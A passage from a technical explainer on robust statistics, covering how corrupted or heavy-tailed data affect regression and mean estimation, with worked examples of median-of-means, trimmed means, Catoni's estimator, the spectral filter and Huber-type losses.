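This is because rows with large features are harder to corrupt convincingly. Suppose there is one feature, and two candidate slopes differ by Δ. Their predictions at x differ by Δ|x|, so the adversary has to corrupt a fraction of about 0.4Δ|x|/σ of the labels there to make the slopes indistinguishable. If the corruption rate can't exceed ε at any x, the adversary can't do this once |x| is above about 2.5εσ/Δ. Rows beyond that point show which slope is right, and a larger training set contains more of them.

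For one feature, the corresponding method keeps only the rows with |x| above a threshold t and fits the line with the smallest sum of absolute errors (median regression). If 10% of the labels are bad, fitting all the rows can give a slope that is wrong by 0.11σ, however large n is. At any single x, the bad labels can shift the median label by at most 0.14σ. If only rows with |x| ≥ 3 are kept, the slope is therefore wrong by at most 0.14σ/3, or 0.047σ, plus sampling error. The sampling error is larger because only 0.27% of normal values are that far out. Diakonikolas and colleagues balance the two errors with a threshold of about √(½ log(nε² + e)). The method is the opposite of the usual advice to discard rows with extreme features, and it is safe only if those features are correct.

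The formula's corruption term shrinks slowly as the number of rows grows. With ten features and ε = 10%, it is 0.063σ for 10,000 rows, 0.038σ for a million and 0.027σ for a billion, up to a constant factor. It shrinks faster if the features have heavier tails, because more rows then have large values. For features with Laplace tails, which fall exponentially, the term is ε/log(nε²/d + e), without the square root. On clean data, the tails of the features do not affect the rate within the family of distributions studied.

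Diakonikolas and colleagues compare seven models of corruption. With normal features and a small ε, the best possible errors are of the following orders:

| What may be wrong | Best possible error | Consistent at fixed ε? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the label, independent of the features | σ√(d/n)/(1 − ε) | Yes |
| Whole label, independent of the features | at most σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)) | Yes |
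| Label, depending on the features, at the same rate ε for every x | σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e)) | Yes |
| Label, at a rate that depends on x and averages ε | σ(√(d/n) + ε) | No |
| Features and label, with a limit on how often corrupted features take any value | σ(√(d/n) + ε) | No |
| Features and label, Huber contamination | σ(√(d/n) + ε) | No |
| Features and label, total variation distance up to ε | at least σ(√(d/n) + ε) | No |

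It matters most in practice whether the corruption rate is constant or only averages ε. If it only averages ε, the adversary can corrupt labels at a rate proportional to |x| and hide a slope difference of about 3εσ at every x. Human annotators may well make more mistakes on unusual rows. To rely on the better guarantee for a constant corruption rate, one would have to show that they don't, and the overall error rate is not enough to show this.

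Chinot's proof fails because the corruption it constructs also changes the distribution of the features, which the model does not allow. This error does not affect the upper bound. The broader claim, that clean features don't improve the rate, is still true for linear regression when only the average corruption rate is limited.

### What is possible in principle but hard to compute

Selecting rows by the overall size of x no longer works when there are many features. For 1,000 independent standard normal features, the length of x is almost always between 29 and 34, so no row stands out. A row can still be extreme in a particular direction, and different rows are extreme in different directions. The method that achieves the better rate therefore examines every direction v and uses the rows with a large projection on v. It looks for coefficients such that, for every v, the residuals in those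 rows do not strongly tend to have the opposite sign to the projection. Nobody knows how to search for these coefficients efficiently when d is large.

Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that no efficient method exists. One result covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages of bounded functions of a row, each known up to a small error. Gradient descent and many other standard methods are of this kind. To reduce the error to σε/K, such an algorithm needs either a number of averages exponential in a power of d, or averages so precise that computing them takes about d^(cK²) rows, where c is a constant. With unlimited computation, a number of rows proportional to d is enough for fixed K and ε. They prove a similar bound for tests based on low-degree polynomials. Both classes are broad, but an efficient algorithm outside them remains possible.

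Median regression on all the rows is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, and its error is of order σ(√(d/n) + ε) when only labels are wrong. So in high dimensions, clean features allow simpler methods, but probably not a smaller error in reasonable time. With one feature, median regression above a threshold is easy to compute and does give a smaller error.

Some problems have no such gap. Efficient algorithms achieve the best possible error for the mean of normal data under Huber contamination, and for regression when the covariance of the features is known. When the covariance is unknown, Pensia and colleagues obtain a corruption term of order σ√ε, and an earlier lower bound for statistical query algorithms suggests that doing better efficiently takes about d² rows. A gap can appear even when the errors are independent of the features. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs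 for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) studies labels that are either exactly right or corrupted. The number of rows needed in principle grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ε), but the number needed by efficient statistical query algorithms appears to grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − ε)².

### How heavy tails and corruption are related

Although heavy tails and corruption are different problems, the best possible errors look alike. When estimating a mean with only a variance σ² assumed, they are of order

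σ(1/√n + √ε) with a fraction ε of corrupted rows, and

σ(1/√n + √(log(1/δ)/n)) on clean data with failure probability δ.

The two are equal if ε = log(1/δ)/n. For 1,000 rows and δ = 0.001, this gives ε = 0.69%, or about seven corrupted rows.

A random sample can miss a group of rows, just as an adversary can remove one. Suppose a small group makes up a fraction log(1/δ)/n of the population. A sample of n rows misses the group entirely with probability (1 − log(1/δ)/n)ⁿ, which is approximately δ. If the group lies at the largest distance that the variance allows, it contributes σ√(log(1/δ)/n) to the mean, and no method can recover that contribution from a sample that lacks the group. Hammouda and colleagues use such groups in their proofs and give the example of 200 rows and δ = 0.05, where the group is 1.5% of the population, or about three rows in a typical sample.

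Cherapanamjeri and Lee (2024), in *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination*, proved a more general connection. Take any estimator that uses no random numbers and that, with probability at least 0.9, achieves a certain accuracy whatever an adversary does to a fraction ε of the rows, for some ε below 0.1. On clean data the same estimator achieves the same accuracy with probability at least

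1 − 2exp(−ε²n).

For ε = 5% and 10,000 rows, the failure probability is below 3 × 10⁻¹¹. This holds for any estimation problem with independent rows from one distribution, however heavy its tails.

The proof measures the distance between two data sets by the number of rows in which they differ, known as the Hamming distance. Call a data set safe if the estimator stays accurate after any change to at most εn of its rows. By assumption, a clean sample is safe with probability at least 0.9. The estimator is also accurate on any sample within distance εn of a safe data set, even if the sample isn't safe itself, because changing at most εn rows of the safe data set produces that sample. It remains to show that almost every sample is this close to a safe data set. Changing one row of a sample changes its distance to the nearest safe data set by at most one, and such a quantity is rarely more than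 a few multiples of √n from its average. Since the distance is zero with probability at least 0.9, its average is also at most a few multiples of √n. For large n, εn is much larger than √n, so the probability that the distance exceeds εn is exponentially small.

The estimator must not use random numbers. One designed to fail at random 5% of the time could still meet the requirement of succeeding with probability 0.9, but it would also fail 5% of the time on clean data.

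The theorem is most useful when ε is not too small. With ε = 1% and 1,000 rows, 2exp(−ε²n) is larger than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. The error it guarantees is also the error under corruption, which for a mean is of order σ√ε and does not shrink as n grows. Cherapanamjeri and Lee therefore limit their claim that robust estimators are optimal for heavy tails to the case where ε is a constant and δ is exponentially small in n. In that range, the result covers mean estimation, covariance estimation and linear regression.

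Cherapanamjeri and Lee showed that the converse is false by constructing an estimator that handles heavy tails but not corrupted rows. It computes a good robust estimate of the mean, then shifts it by an amount that depends on how far away the most distant rows lie. In a clean heavy-tailed sample, the number of rows beyond a given distance falls quickly enough as the distance grows to keep the shift small, so the estimator achieves the sub-Gaussian rate. But an adversary can place a fraction ε of the rows at any distance and make the shift as large as desired.

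Cherapanamjeri and Lee proved that, for ε = 10% and δ exponentially small in n, any preprocessing step that turned every method for heavy tails into a method for corruption would have to output a data set in which at least 99% of the rows together have a mean close to the true mean and a limited variance. Such a step would already have to solve most of the robust estimation problem. So a method with a guarantee only for heavy tails needs separate evidence before anyone uses it on data that may be corrupted.

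### What the data cannot reveal

In general, the corruption fraction can't be estimated from the rows. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) gives two examples with one normally distributed feature. In the first, clean data with a slope of 0 can have the same distribution as data with a slope of 0.01 in which a third of the rows are corrupted. In the second, only labels may be wrong, in a way that depends on the feature, and clean data with a slope of 0 can have the same distribution as data with a slope of 0.07 and 40% bad labels. In each example, a confidence interval that is valid for both the clean and the corrupted data has to contain both slopes, no matter how many rows there are.

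Not knowing ε does less harm to the estimate than to its error bars. Diakonikolas and colleagues note in their regression paper that a standard procedure can choose the threshold t from the data without knowing ε and still achieve the best rate. Confidence intervals are another matter. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, studied the mean of normal data with known variance under Huber contamination. With ε known, the best interval has a width of order 1/√n + ε. With ε unknown, it is of order

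1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε).

Even with perfectly clean data, halving the width of the interval requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to 10¹², because the interval must stay valid under corruption and we can't confirm that there is none. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extended the result to d dimensions, where n/d replaces n, and also found evidence of a computational barrier. To reach a width of order 1/√m, a statistical query algorithm needs a number of rows that grows as d to a power proportional to m. In practice, it makes more sense to fix an upper limit on ε in advance and report error bars for that limit.

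One exception is when label errors are independent of the features. Xie and colleagues then construct intervals for a regression coefficient of width proportional to 1/((1 − ε)√n) without knowing ε. For each candidate coefficient, they squash the residuals to at most 1 in size and check whether they are still correlated with the feature. At the true coefficient, the errors are unrelated to the feature, so they average out even if they are numerous. The theory requires n to be large compared with d². In simulations with 20 features, 200 or 1,000 rows and up to 80% bad labels, the intervals contained the true coefficient at least the intended 95% of the time. But Xie and colleagues also show that the method's two assumptions, clean features and errors independent of them, are essentially necessary.

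Assumptions about moments can't be verified from a sample either, because the extremes may be missing from it, as in the all-zero training sets described earlier. These unseen values can shift the true mean by any amount. Hammouda and colleagues cite a 1956 proof by Bahadur and Savage that, for any method that always returns a finite confidence interval for the mean, there are distributions with finite variance for which the interval almost never contains the mean. Conversely, cutting off a distribution with infinite variance at some enormous value makes all its moments finite, with almost no effect on samples of realistic size. A Hill plot can't rule out such a cutoff, because it describes the tail only as far out as the sample reaches.

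Hammouda and colleagues strengthen the assumption of finite variance by requiring, roughly, that values that are not too extreme account for at least a share α of the variance. The best interval then has a width of order σ√(log(1/δ)/(nα)), as if the sample had only nα rows. They also prove that no method can adapt to α, so the user must supply it.

### Choosing a value for ε

The rows alone don't determine ε, so one has to get it by checking them against something outside the data set or by knowing where they came from. To audit the data, one draws rows at random and compares them with the original forms, repeats the measurements or asks experts to label them again. If 300 random rows contain no errors, ε is below 1% with 95% confidence. If 500 random rows contain five errors, the upper limit at the same confidence is about 2.1%, and the guarantee should use this limit rather than the observed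 1%.

An audit finds only errors that the auditor can recognise, and someone who plants rows, for instance to create a backdoor, can make each one look correct. The overall proportion of bad rows also doesn't show whether they are concentrated among rows with extreme features, which determines whether the better rate for clean features applies. Auditing a larger sample of rows with extreme features would help to show this.

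To guard against deliberate corruption, ε should include all the rows that an adversary could control, even without signs of an attack. If 2% of the rows come from a public web form and ordinary typing errors affect another 0.5%, then ε is 2.5%. Errors from a common source should be counted together. If one contractor labelled 3% of the rows, ε should be 3%, because a careless or dishonest contractor could corrupt them all.

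Setting ε too high reduces accuracy somewhat. If we assume only that the variance is bounded, raising ε from 1% to 4% doubles the unavoidable error from 0.1σ to 0.2σ. Setting ε too low is worse, because the guarantee no longer applies and the error may be unbounded.

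## Robust replacements for the average

ERM ranks models by their average loss, and gradient-based training updates a model using the average gradient. Most robust training methods replace these averages with estimators that a few rows can't move far. For a list of numbers, the main candidates are median-of-means, the trimmed mean and Catoni's estimator. Lists of vectors, such as gradients, need another technique, the spectral filter.

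### Median-of-means

The median-of-means estimator splits the n values at random into k blocks of m = n/k values each, averages each block, and takes the median of the k averages. The tuning parameter is k, and the estimator reduces to the average when k = 1 and to the median when k = n.

Lugosi and Mendelson give a short proof that this works whenever the variance σ² is finite. A block average has variance σ²/m, so by Chebyshev's inequality it misses the mean μ by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half of the block averages do. This is like getting k/2 or more heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time, and Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of that at no more than exp(−k/8). With k = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, the failure probability is at most δ and the error is at most about

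σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, this means 56 blocks of about 18 values and an error of at most about 0.47σ, compared with 1.0σ for the ordinary average. In the earlier example, one training set in 1,000 contains a single value of ±1,000σ among zeros. That value changes the average of only one of the 56 blocks, so the median of the block averages is still exactly zero.

The guarantee is better than Chebyshev's only if 32 log(1/δ) is smaller than 1/δ, which requires δ below about 0.006. At δ = 0.1 the guarantee allows an error of 0.27σ, while Chebyshev's allows 0.10σ for the average. Median-of-means is also somewhat less accurate than the average on well-behaved data. Lugosi and Mendelson cite a result that, if the third moment is finite and k grows more slowly than √n, the errors of median-of-means in large samples have 1.25 times the spread of the average's. The average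 would have the same spread with 36% fewer rows.

### Wrong rows and the number of blocks

A wrong row spoils the mean of at most one block. With 56 blocks, 28 wrong rows in different blocks, or 2.8% of 1,000 rows, are enough to move the median anywhere. The number of blocks must therefore exceed 2εn, twice the number of wrong rows, and should do so by a comfortable margin because the means of some clean blocks will be far from the true mean by chance.

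Suppose that ten of the 1,000 rows are wrong, and use 100 blocks of ten. If the median of the block averages misses the true mean by more than 0.69σ, then at least 50 block averages do too. At most ten of these contain a wrong row, so at least 40 of the 100 averages of the original, clean blocks must also miss by more than 0.69σ. Each does so with probability at most 0.21, so by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that 40 or more do is below 0.001. The ten wrong rows therefore raise the guaranteed error bound from 0.47σ to 0.69σ.

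de Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, proved that median-of-means achieves the best possible order of error under strong contamination when only the variance is finite,

σ(√(log(1/δ)/n) + √ε),

for any ε up to 40%. They set k to between 2 and 2.5 times εn, or to a multiple of log(1/δ) if that is larger.

With this choice of k, the error stays of order σ√ε even on data where a much smaller error is possible. For example, with normal data, ε = 1% and 2.5εn blocks, each block has 40 rows. If the wrong rows are all huge and positive, they ruin about a third of the blocks, and the median moves to roughly the 75th percentile of the clean block averages, an error of 0.1σ at any sample size. The ordinary median of the same rows would be off by only 0.013σ.

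Using more, smaller blocks helps on symmetric data, but on skewed data it adds an error because the median differs from the mean. For an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the median is 0.69. Averaging within blocks removes most of this skew only if the blocks are large. De Juan and Mazuelas show that with k of order ε^(2/3)n blocks, the corruption error falls to order σε^(2/3) for light-tailed data, and that for some skewed light-tailed distributions no choice of k improves on this order.

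### The trimmed mean

Sort the values, discard the k smallest and the k largest, and average the rest. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, recommend

k = εn + log(4/δ),

with the first term rounded down and the second rounded up. For 1,000 rows and δ = 0.001, that is nine values from each end if the data are clean, and 19 if ε = 1%.

Because this removes at least as many values from each end as there are wrong rows, any wrong value that survives lies between two genuine ones. The logarithmic term is there to trim genuine extremes, which biases the estimate, but the bias shrinks as n grows because the term adds a fixed number of trimmed values. For a Pareto distribution with tail exponent 3, removing nine values from each end makes the average about 3% too low with 1,000 rows and 0.2% too low with 100,000. If ε is 1%, however, the method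 always trims at least 1% from each end, so adding rows does not eliminate the bias.

Oliveira and colleagues proved that the error has the best possible order for corrupted data with finite variance, and for heavier and lighter tails, all with the same k, whereas median-of-means needs a different k for light tails. The method's main drawback is that the user has to supply ε. An upper limit on ε is enough, as Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) point out for a variant of the method in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, but the guaranteed error is then the one for that limit.

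The proofs give poor constants. For clean data with finite variance, Oliveira and colleagues' explicit bound is 1.6σ at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, which is worse than Chebyshev's bound for the plain average. Lugosi and Mendelson's variant computes cutoffs from one half of the rows, moves any value in the other half that lies beyond a cutoff to that cutoff, and then averages that other half. This makes the proof simple, but for 1,000 rows and ε = 1% the formula puts the cutoffs 28% of the way in from each end of the sorted values.

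Trimmed means perform better in practice than these numbers indicate. Oliveira and colleagues recount that Stigler compared methods on real data sets in 1977 and found that trimming 10% from each end was often among the best. A later reanalysis did not fully confirm his ranking but found that trimming did well. For regression, *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression* (Oliveira and Resende, 2023) reports that a method based on trimmed means often beat both least squares and median-of-means methods on synthetic data.

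### Catoni's estimator

The ordinary average is the number y for which the differences Xᵢ − y add up to zero. Catoni passes each difference through a function that grows slowly, and solves

Σψ((Xᵢ − y)/T) = 0, where ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x).

Near zero, ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so differences well below the tuning parameter T count nearly in full, while larger ones count for much less. T is about σ√(n/(2 log(2/δ))), or 8.2σ for 1,000 rows and δ = 0.001. A row 3σ from the centre then counts as if it were 2.95σ away, and a row 1,000σ away as if it were 73σ away. In the unlucky training set with one value of 1,000σ, the estimate is off by 0.07σ instead of σ.

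The logarithm in ψ is what lets the proof work with a finite variance alone. To bound the chance that a sum is large, one usually bounds the expectation of its exponential, which may be infinite for heavy-tailed data. Here the exponential cancels the logarithm. The expectation of exp(ψ((X − y)/T)) is at most

1 + (μ − y)/T + (σ² + (μ − y)²)/(2T²),

which involves only the mean and variance. With the best T, the error is at most

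σ√(2 log(2/δ)/(n − 2 log(2/δ)))

except with probability δ. At n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001 this is 0.124σ, and the corresponding bound for the average of normal data is 0.123σ. The following table gives the proved bounds for 1,000 clean rows, in units of σ, when the only assumption is a finite variance:

| δ | Average | Median-of-means | Trimmed mean | Catoni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
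| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 1.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.54 | 1.8 | 0.14 |

The difference matters most in a search over many models. For the 17 trillion candidate models considered earlier, the error bound is about 590,000σ for the plain average, 1.0σ for median-of-means and 0.27σ for Catoni's estimator. Confidence intervals also became more than 25% narrower in Catoni's less extreme experiments, which used mixtures of two or three normal distributions and 100 to 2,000 rows.

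T depends on σ, which is rarely known. An upper bound on σ can be used instead, but it then also replaces σ in the error bound. When no upper bound is known, Catoni uses Lepski's method, which computes a confidence interval for each of a series of guesses at the variance and returns the midpoint of the smallest interval that overlaps all the larger ones. The resulting estimate is nearly as accurate as if σ were known, but its error bound remains unknown because it depends on the true variance.

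A single wrong row can in principle still move the estimate arbitrarily far, because the logarithm grows slowly but without limit. Catoni also allows a version of ψ that stays at log 2 once x exceeds 1. With that version and the same T, ten wrong rows in 1,000 shift the estimate by only about 0.06σ if the other rows lie within a few standard deviations of the mean. De Juan and Mazuelas cite a proof that estimators of this type can have the best possible order of error with up to 36% corruption, but ψ then has to suit the distribution, as does the number of blocks in median-of-means.

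### No estimator works for every δ

All three methods need δ in advance, since it determines the number of blocks, the amount of trimming or the scale T. This is unavoidable when the variance is only assumed to be finite, because Lugosi and Mendelson prove that no single estimator can then achieve the sub-Gaussian rate for every δ.

Their argument uses counts of rare events. Suppose each of 10,000 rows records a number of insurance claims, following a Poisson distribution. In one population the rows contain one claim in total on average, and in another they contain 100. If a training set has exactly 100 claims, those claims fall on the rows at random in either population, so once the total is known, the rows contain no further information about which population they came from.

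In the second population, totals of exactly 100 are common, so an estimator with the rate for normal data at δ = 0.01 must return at least 67 claims per 10,000 rows for most training sets with that total. In the first population, a total of 100 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹, and an estimator with the same rate at δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹ must return at most 28 for at least half of the training sets with that total. These requirements conflict, so no estimator can have this rate at both values of δ.

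The conflict arises only at extremely small δ, and slightly stronger assumptions remove it for any δ of practical interest. If the third moment is finite, median-of-means with about √n blocks has the sub-Gaussian rate for every δ down to roughly exp(−c√n), where the constant c depends on the distribution. Oliveira and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed amount of trimming when some moment above the second is finite. Catoni's estimator with T = σ√(n/2) doesn't depend on δ. Its bound grows with log(1/δ) rather than √log(1/δ), but at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001 it is only 0.19σ.

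### When the variance is infinite

As noted earlier, squared losses can have infinite variance even if the labels do not. Suppose that only the moment of order 1 + a is finite, with a between 0 and 1. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, show that median-of-means then has an error of order

(log(1/δ)/n)^(a/(1+a)),

and Lugosi and Mendelson give a matching lower bound for every estimator. For a = 1/2, the error shrinks as the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many rows instead of four.

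The effect of corruption also grows, from order √ε to ε^(a/(1+a)). With 1% of rows corrupted and a = 1/2, the effect is of order 0.22 instead of 0.10, in units set by the size of the moment. De Juan and Mazuelas state that median-of-means still tolerates up to 40% corruption. The guarantee they cite for Catoni-type estimators covers up to 26% at a = 0.5 and 16% at a = 0.1.

Bubeck and colleagues also analysed a simpler method, which drops all values beyond a certain distance from zero and averages the rest. It has the same order of error, but the result depends on where zero is on the scale, so the same temperatures could give different answers in kelvin and in degrees Celsius. Measuring distances from a rough robust estimate of the centre avoids this.

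### From numbers to vectors

A gradient is a vector with one entry per model parameter, so robust gradient descent and Sever, a method that filters rows by their gradients, need a robust mean in d dimensions. The error is now the length of the difference between the estimated and true mean vectors. Let V be the sum of the variances of the d coordinates and λ the largest variance in any direction. For normal data, the plain average has an error of at most

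√(V/n) + √(2λ log(1/δ)/n)

except with probability δ, and an estimator for heavy-tailed vectors is sub-Gaussian if it matches this up to constants. The number of dimensions affects only V, and δ affects only the term with λ. With 500 uncorrelated features of variance 1, 10,000 rows and δ = 0.001, the two terms are 0.22 and 0.03 when we ignore constants.

The obvious extension is to apply a robust estimator to each coordinate separately. For median-of-means, this gives an error of order √(V log(d/δ)/n), or 0.81 in the same example, because the logarithm now multiplies all of V. The geometric median of the block averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them, is easy to compute and lowers the error to order √(V log(1/δ)/n), or 0.59, but the logarithm still multiplies V.

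Trimming each coordinate separately can be even worse. Suppose that each of 500 independent features is 10 with probability 1% and otherwise 0, so its mean is 0.1 and its variance is about 1. With 1,000 rows, trimming 19 values from each end removes nearly all the tens, so each coordinate's estimate is close to zero. The total error is about 0.1 × √500, or 2.2, even though no data is corrupted, while the plain average would be off by only about 0.7. In general, separate trimming can produce an error of order √(dε).

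Trimming works much better here in the direction that adds up all 500 features, because the rare tens largely even out and the sum has nearly normal tails. This suggests estimating the mean in every direction and then looking for a vector that agrees with all the estimates. Lugosi and Mendelson's vector version of the trimmed mean does this. It has the best possible order of error under both heavy tails and strong contamination, but computing it takes time exponential in d.

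### Why removing distant rows fails

Deleting the rows far from the centre does not reliably remove corruption in many dimensions, because corrupted rows can be as close to the centre as uncorrupted ones. With d = 500 independent normal features of variance 1, an uncorrupted row is about √500, or 22, standard deviations from the centre. An adversary can place 1% of the rows at that distance, all in the same direction, without any of them looking unusual. These rows shift the mean by 0.01 × 22, or 0.22. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can also have an error of order ε√d, where ε is the fraction of corrupted rows.

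If the planted rows pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel out. With 10,000 rows, 100 such planted rows would shift the mean by only about 0.02. To do serious damage the planted rows have to agree on a direction, and this leaves a trace. The variance in that direction rises from 1 to

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 500 ≈ 5.9.

The same reasoning works for any planted rows. If a fraction ε of the rows shifts the mean by Δ, those rows must lie at an average distance of Δ/ε in the direction of the shift, and they add about ε(Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε to the variance. So if the variance is at most 1 + s in every direction, they can have shifted the mean by at most about √(εs), which is 0.07 when ε = 1% and s = 0.5. We can therefore check that the mean is nearly right by computing the largest variance in any direction of the corrupted data, without knowing which rows are wrong.

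This ignores the adversary's option of deleting honest rows. Deleting those with extreme values lowers the variance, so planted rows can add that much variance back without raising the total. If the honest data are sub-Gaussian, deleting a fraction ε lowers the variance by at most order ε log(1/ε). Substituting this for s gives an error of order ε√log(1/ε). If the honest data only have finite variance, a fraction ε of the rows may account for nearly all of it. Deleting them can then lower the variance by order 1, which gives an error of order √ε. These are the unavoidable errors found earlier for a single number, and neither depends on d.

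### The spectral filter

Diakonikolas and Kane turn this into an algorithm. For honest data with variance at most 1 in every direction, it works as follows:

1. Delete any rows that are obviously too far from the coordinate-wise median.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining rows.
3. Find the direction of largest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.
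4. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold, return the mean and stop.
5. Otherwise, give each row a score equal to its squared distance from the mean along that direction. Keep the scores of the εn highest-scoring rows and set the others to zero.
6. Draw a random number between zero and the highest score, delete every row that scores at least that much, and go back to step 2.

In the example with 500 features, the planted rows each score about 490, whereas an honest row five standard deviations out scores about 25. One pass removes all the planted rows. Against a cleverer adversary, the filter also deletes some honest rows. But whenever the variance is well above the threshold, the wrong rows account for at least half of the total score, so each pass is expected to remove at least as many wrong rows as honest ones. Since there are at most εn wrong rows, the filter is unlikely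 to delete many more than εn honest rows. Each pass deletes at least the highest-scoring row, so the procedure must end.

The filter can miss some corrupted rows, because those left when it stops add too little variance in any direction to move the mean far.

The user has to choose ε and the threshold. The threshold must allow for chance, since even 10,000 clean normal rows with 500 features have a variance of about 1.5 in some direction. With 100,000 rows the figure is 1.15, so a lower threshold is safe. In step 6, the user can instead delete each row independently with probability proportional to its score, or lower the weights of rows rather than delete them. Diakonikolas and Kane report that randomised filtering usually needs only a few passes on real data with planted outliers. Lowering weights can take as many passes as there are wrong rows.

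### Heavy tails and the best rates for vectors

The filter was designed for wrong rows, but it also handles genuine extremes. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, proved that a heavy-tailed sample almost always contains a large, well-behaved subset. The share of rows outside this subset is of order log(1/δ)/n, so one can treat them as additional corruption and run the filter with

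ε′ = ε + log(1/δ)/n,

up to a constant factor. Cherapanamjeri and Lee found the same correspondence between δ and ε in their comparison of heavy tails and corruption. The filter's error is then within a factor of √log d of the best possible. The following table gives the best possible orders, with constants dropped. The last column is for 500 uncorrelated features of variance 1, 100,000 rows, δ = 0.001 and, where there is corruption, ε = 1%.

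| Honest data | Corruption | Best possible error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite variance | None | √(V/n) + √(λ log(1/δ)/n) | 0.08 |
| Finite variance | Fraction ε | √(V/n) + √(λ log(1/δ)/n) + √(λε) | 0.18 |
| Sub-Gaussian, variance 1 in every direction | Fraction ε | √(d/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n) + ε√log(1/ε) | 0.10 |

To remove the extra √log d, Diakonikolas and colleagues split the rows at random into about ε′n blocks and then run the filter on the block averages. This was the first efficient method with exactly the sub-Gaussian rate under strong contamination. As with median-of-means for single numbers, the corruption error stays at order √ε even if the uncorrupted data are normally distributed, so it is better to filter the rows themselves on light-tailed data.

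Even then, an error below order √ε requires knowing the covariance of the honest data, or at least knowing that the variance is the same in every direction. Otherwise, high variance in a direction may come from the honest rows rather than the corrupted ones. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid this requirement in general. Gradients rarely satisfy it because their variance usually differs greatly between parameters, so √ε is the realistic target for training.

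## Regression with bounded-influence losses and screened features

Robust regression can keep the average loss but use a loss that grows more slowly than the squared error. This takes less computation than replacing the average. It limits the damage from wrong labels but not from wrong features, which need a separate screening step.

### Absolute, Huber and trimmed losses

Let r = y − xᵀβ be the residual of a row under the coefficients β. Least squares minimises the average of r²/2, where the factor of a half only simplifies the gradient. To reduce this average, β has to move in the direction of the average of r·x. We call r·x the row's pull. At the best fit, the pulls of all the rows cancel out. Other losses change the first factor of the pull:

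| Method | Loss of one row | Pull of one row |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | r²/2 | r·x |
| Absolute loss | size of r | +x if r is positive, −x if it is negative |
| Huber loss, threshold T | r²/2 up to size T, then a straight line with slope T | r·x, with r cut off at ±T |
| Least trimmed squares | r²/2, or 0 for the m largest residuals | r·x, or 0 for the m largest residuals |

With a very large T, the Huber loss gives least squares, and as T goes to zero its fit approaches that of the absolute loss. Both the absolute and Huber losses are convex, so a standard solver can find the best fit. Least trimmed squares is not convex, and an exact solution requires comparing all the ways of leaving out m rows. In practice, one fits all the rows, drops the m rows with the largest residuals, refits, and repeats until the dropped rows stay the same.

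### The ten-row example under robust losses

All three methods work well when only a label is wrong. For example, if the rows x = 1, …, 10 have labels y = 2x and the last label is changed from 20 to −180, least squares gives a slope of −3.19. Under absolute loss, the bad row pulls the slope down with a force of 10, but the nine good rows pull it up with a combined force of 45 whenever it falls below 2, so the fitted slope is exactly 2.

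With a Huber threshold of 1, the bad row's gradient again has magnitude 10. If the slope is 2 − e, the good rows' gradient has magnitude 285e in the opposite direction, since 285 is the sum of their x². The two cancel at e = 0.035, so the fitted slope is 1.965. Least trimmed squares with m = 1 starts from the least-squares fit, drops the bad row because its residual of −148 is the largest in absolute value, and returns a slope of 2.

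Suppose we restore the label and add the row (100, 0). Under absolute loss, the new row contributes a gradient of magnitude 100 whenever the line misses it, while the ten good rows together contribute at most 55. The fitted slope is therefore 0, and the line passes through the bad row. The same happens whenever one row's feature is larger than the sum of all the others.

The Huber loss with threshold 1 gives a slope of 0.0055, even worse than the 0.074 from least squares. Near a slope of zero, the good rows have residuals between 2 and 20, so the Huber loss treats them all as outliers and reduces their combined pull from 770 to 55. The bad row's residual is only −0.55, so the loss does not reduce its pull. In general, these losses limit r but not x in the product r·x, and a row with a large enough x can keep its own residual small.

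For least trimmed squares, the best solution still drops (100, 0) and gives a slope of 2, but the usual search does not find it. Starting from least squares, the search drops (10, 20) and refits to get a slope of 0.055. It then stops because (10, 20) still has the largest residual. The search would reach 2 from any starting slope above 0.18.

Losses whose pull fades to zero for very large residuals have a similar problem. *Bayesian X-Learner* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how a treatment's effects vary, uses one of these, the Welsch loss, whose pull is r·exp(−r²/(2c²))·x. With c = 1 in the example, the point (100, 0) has negligible pull at the correct slope of 2, so that slope is a solution. But a slope close to zero is also a solution, and the result depends on where the search starts.

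With c = 1 in the example, the point (100, 0) has no noticeable effect at a slope of 2, so the correct slope is a solution. But a second solution is close to zero, and the result depends on where the search starts.

### Choosing the Huber threshold

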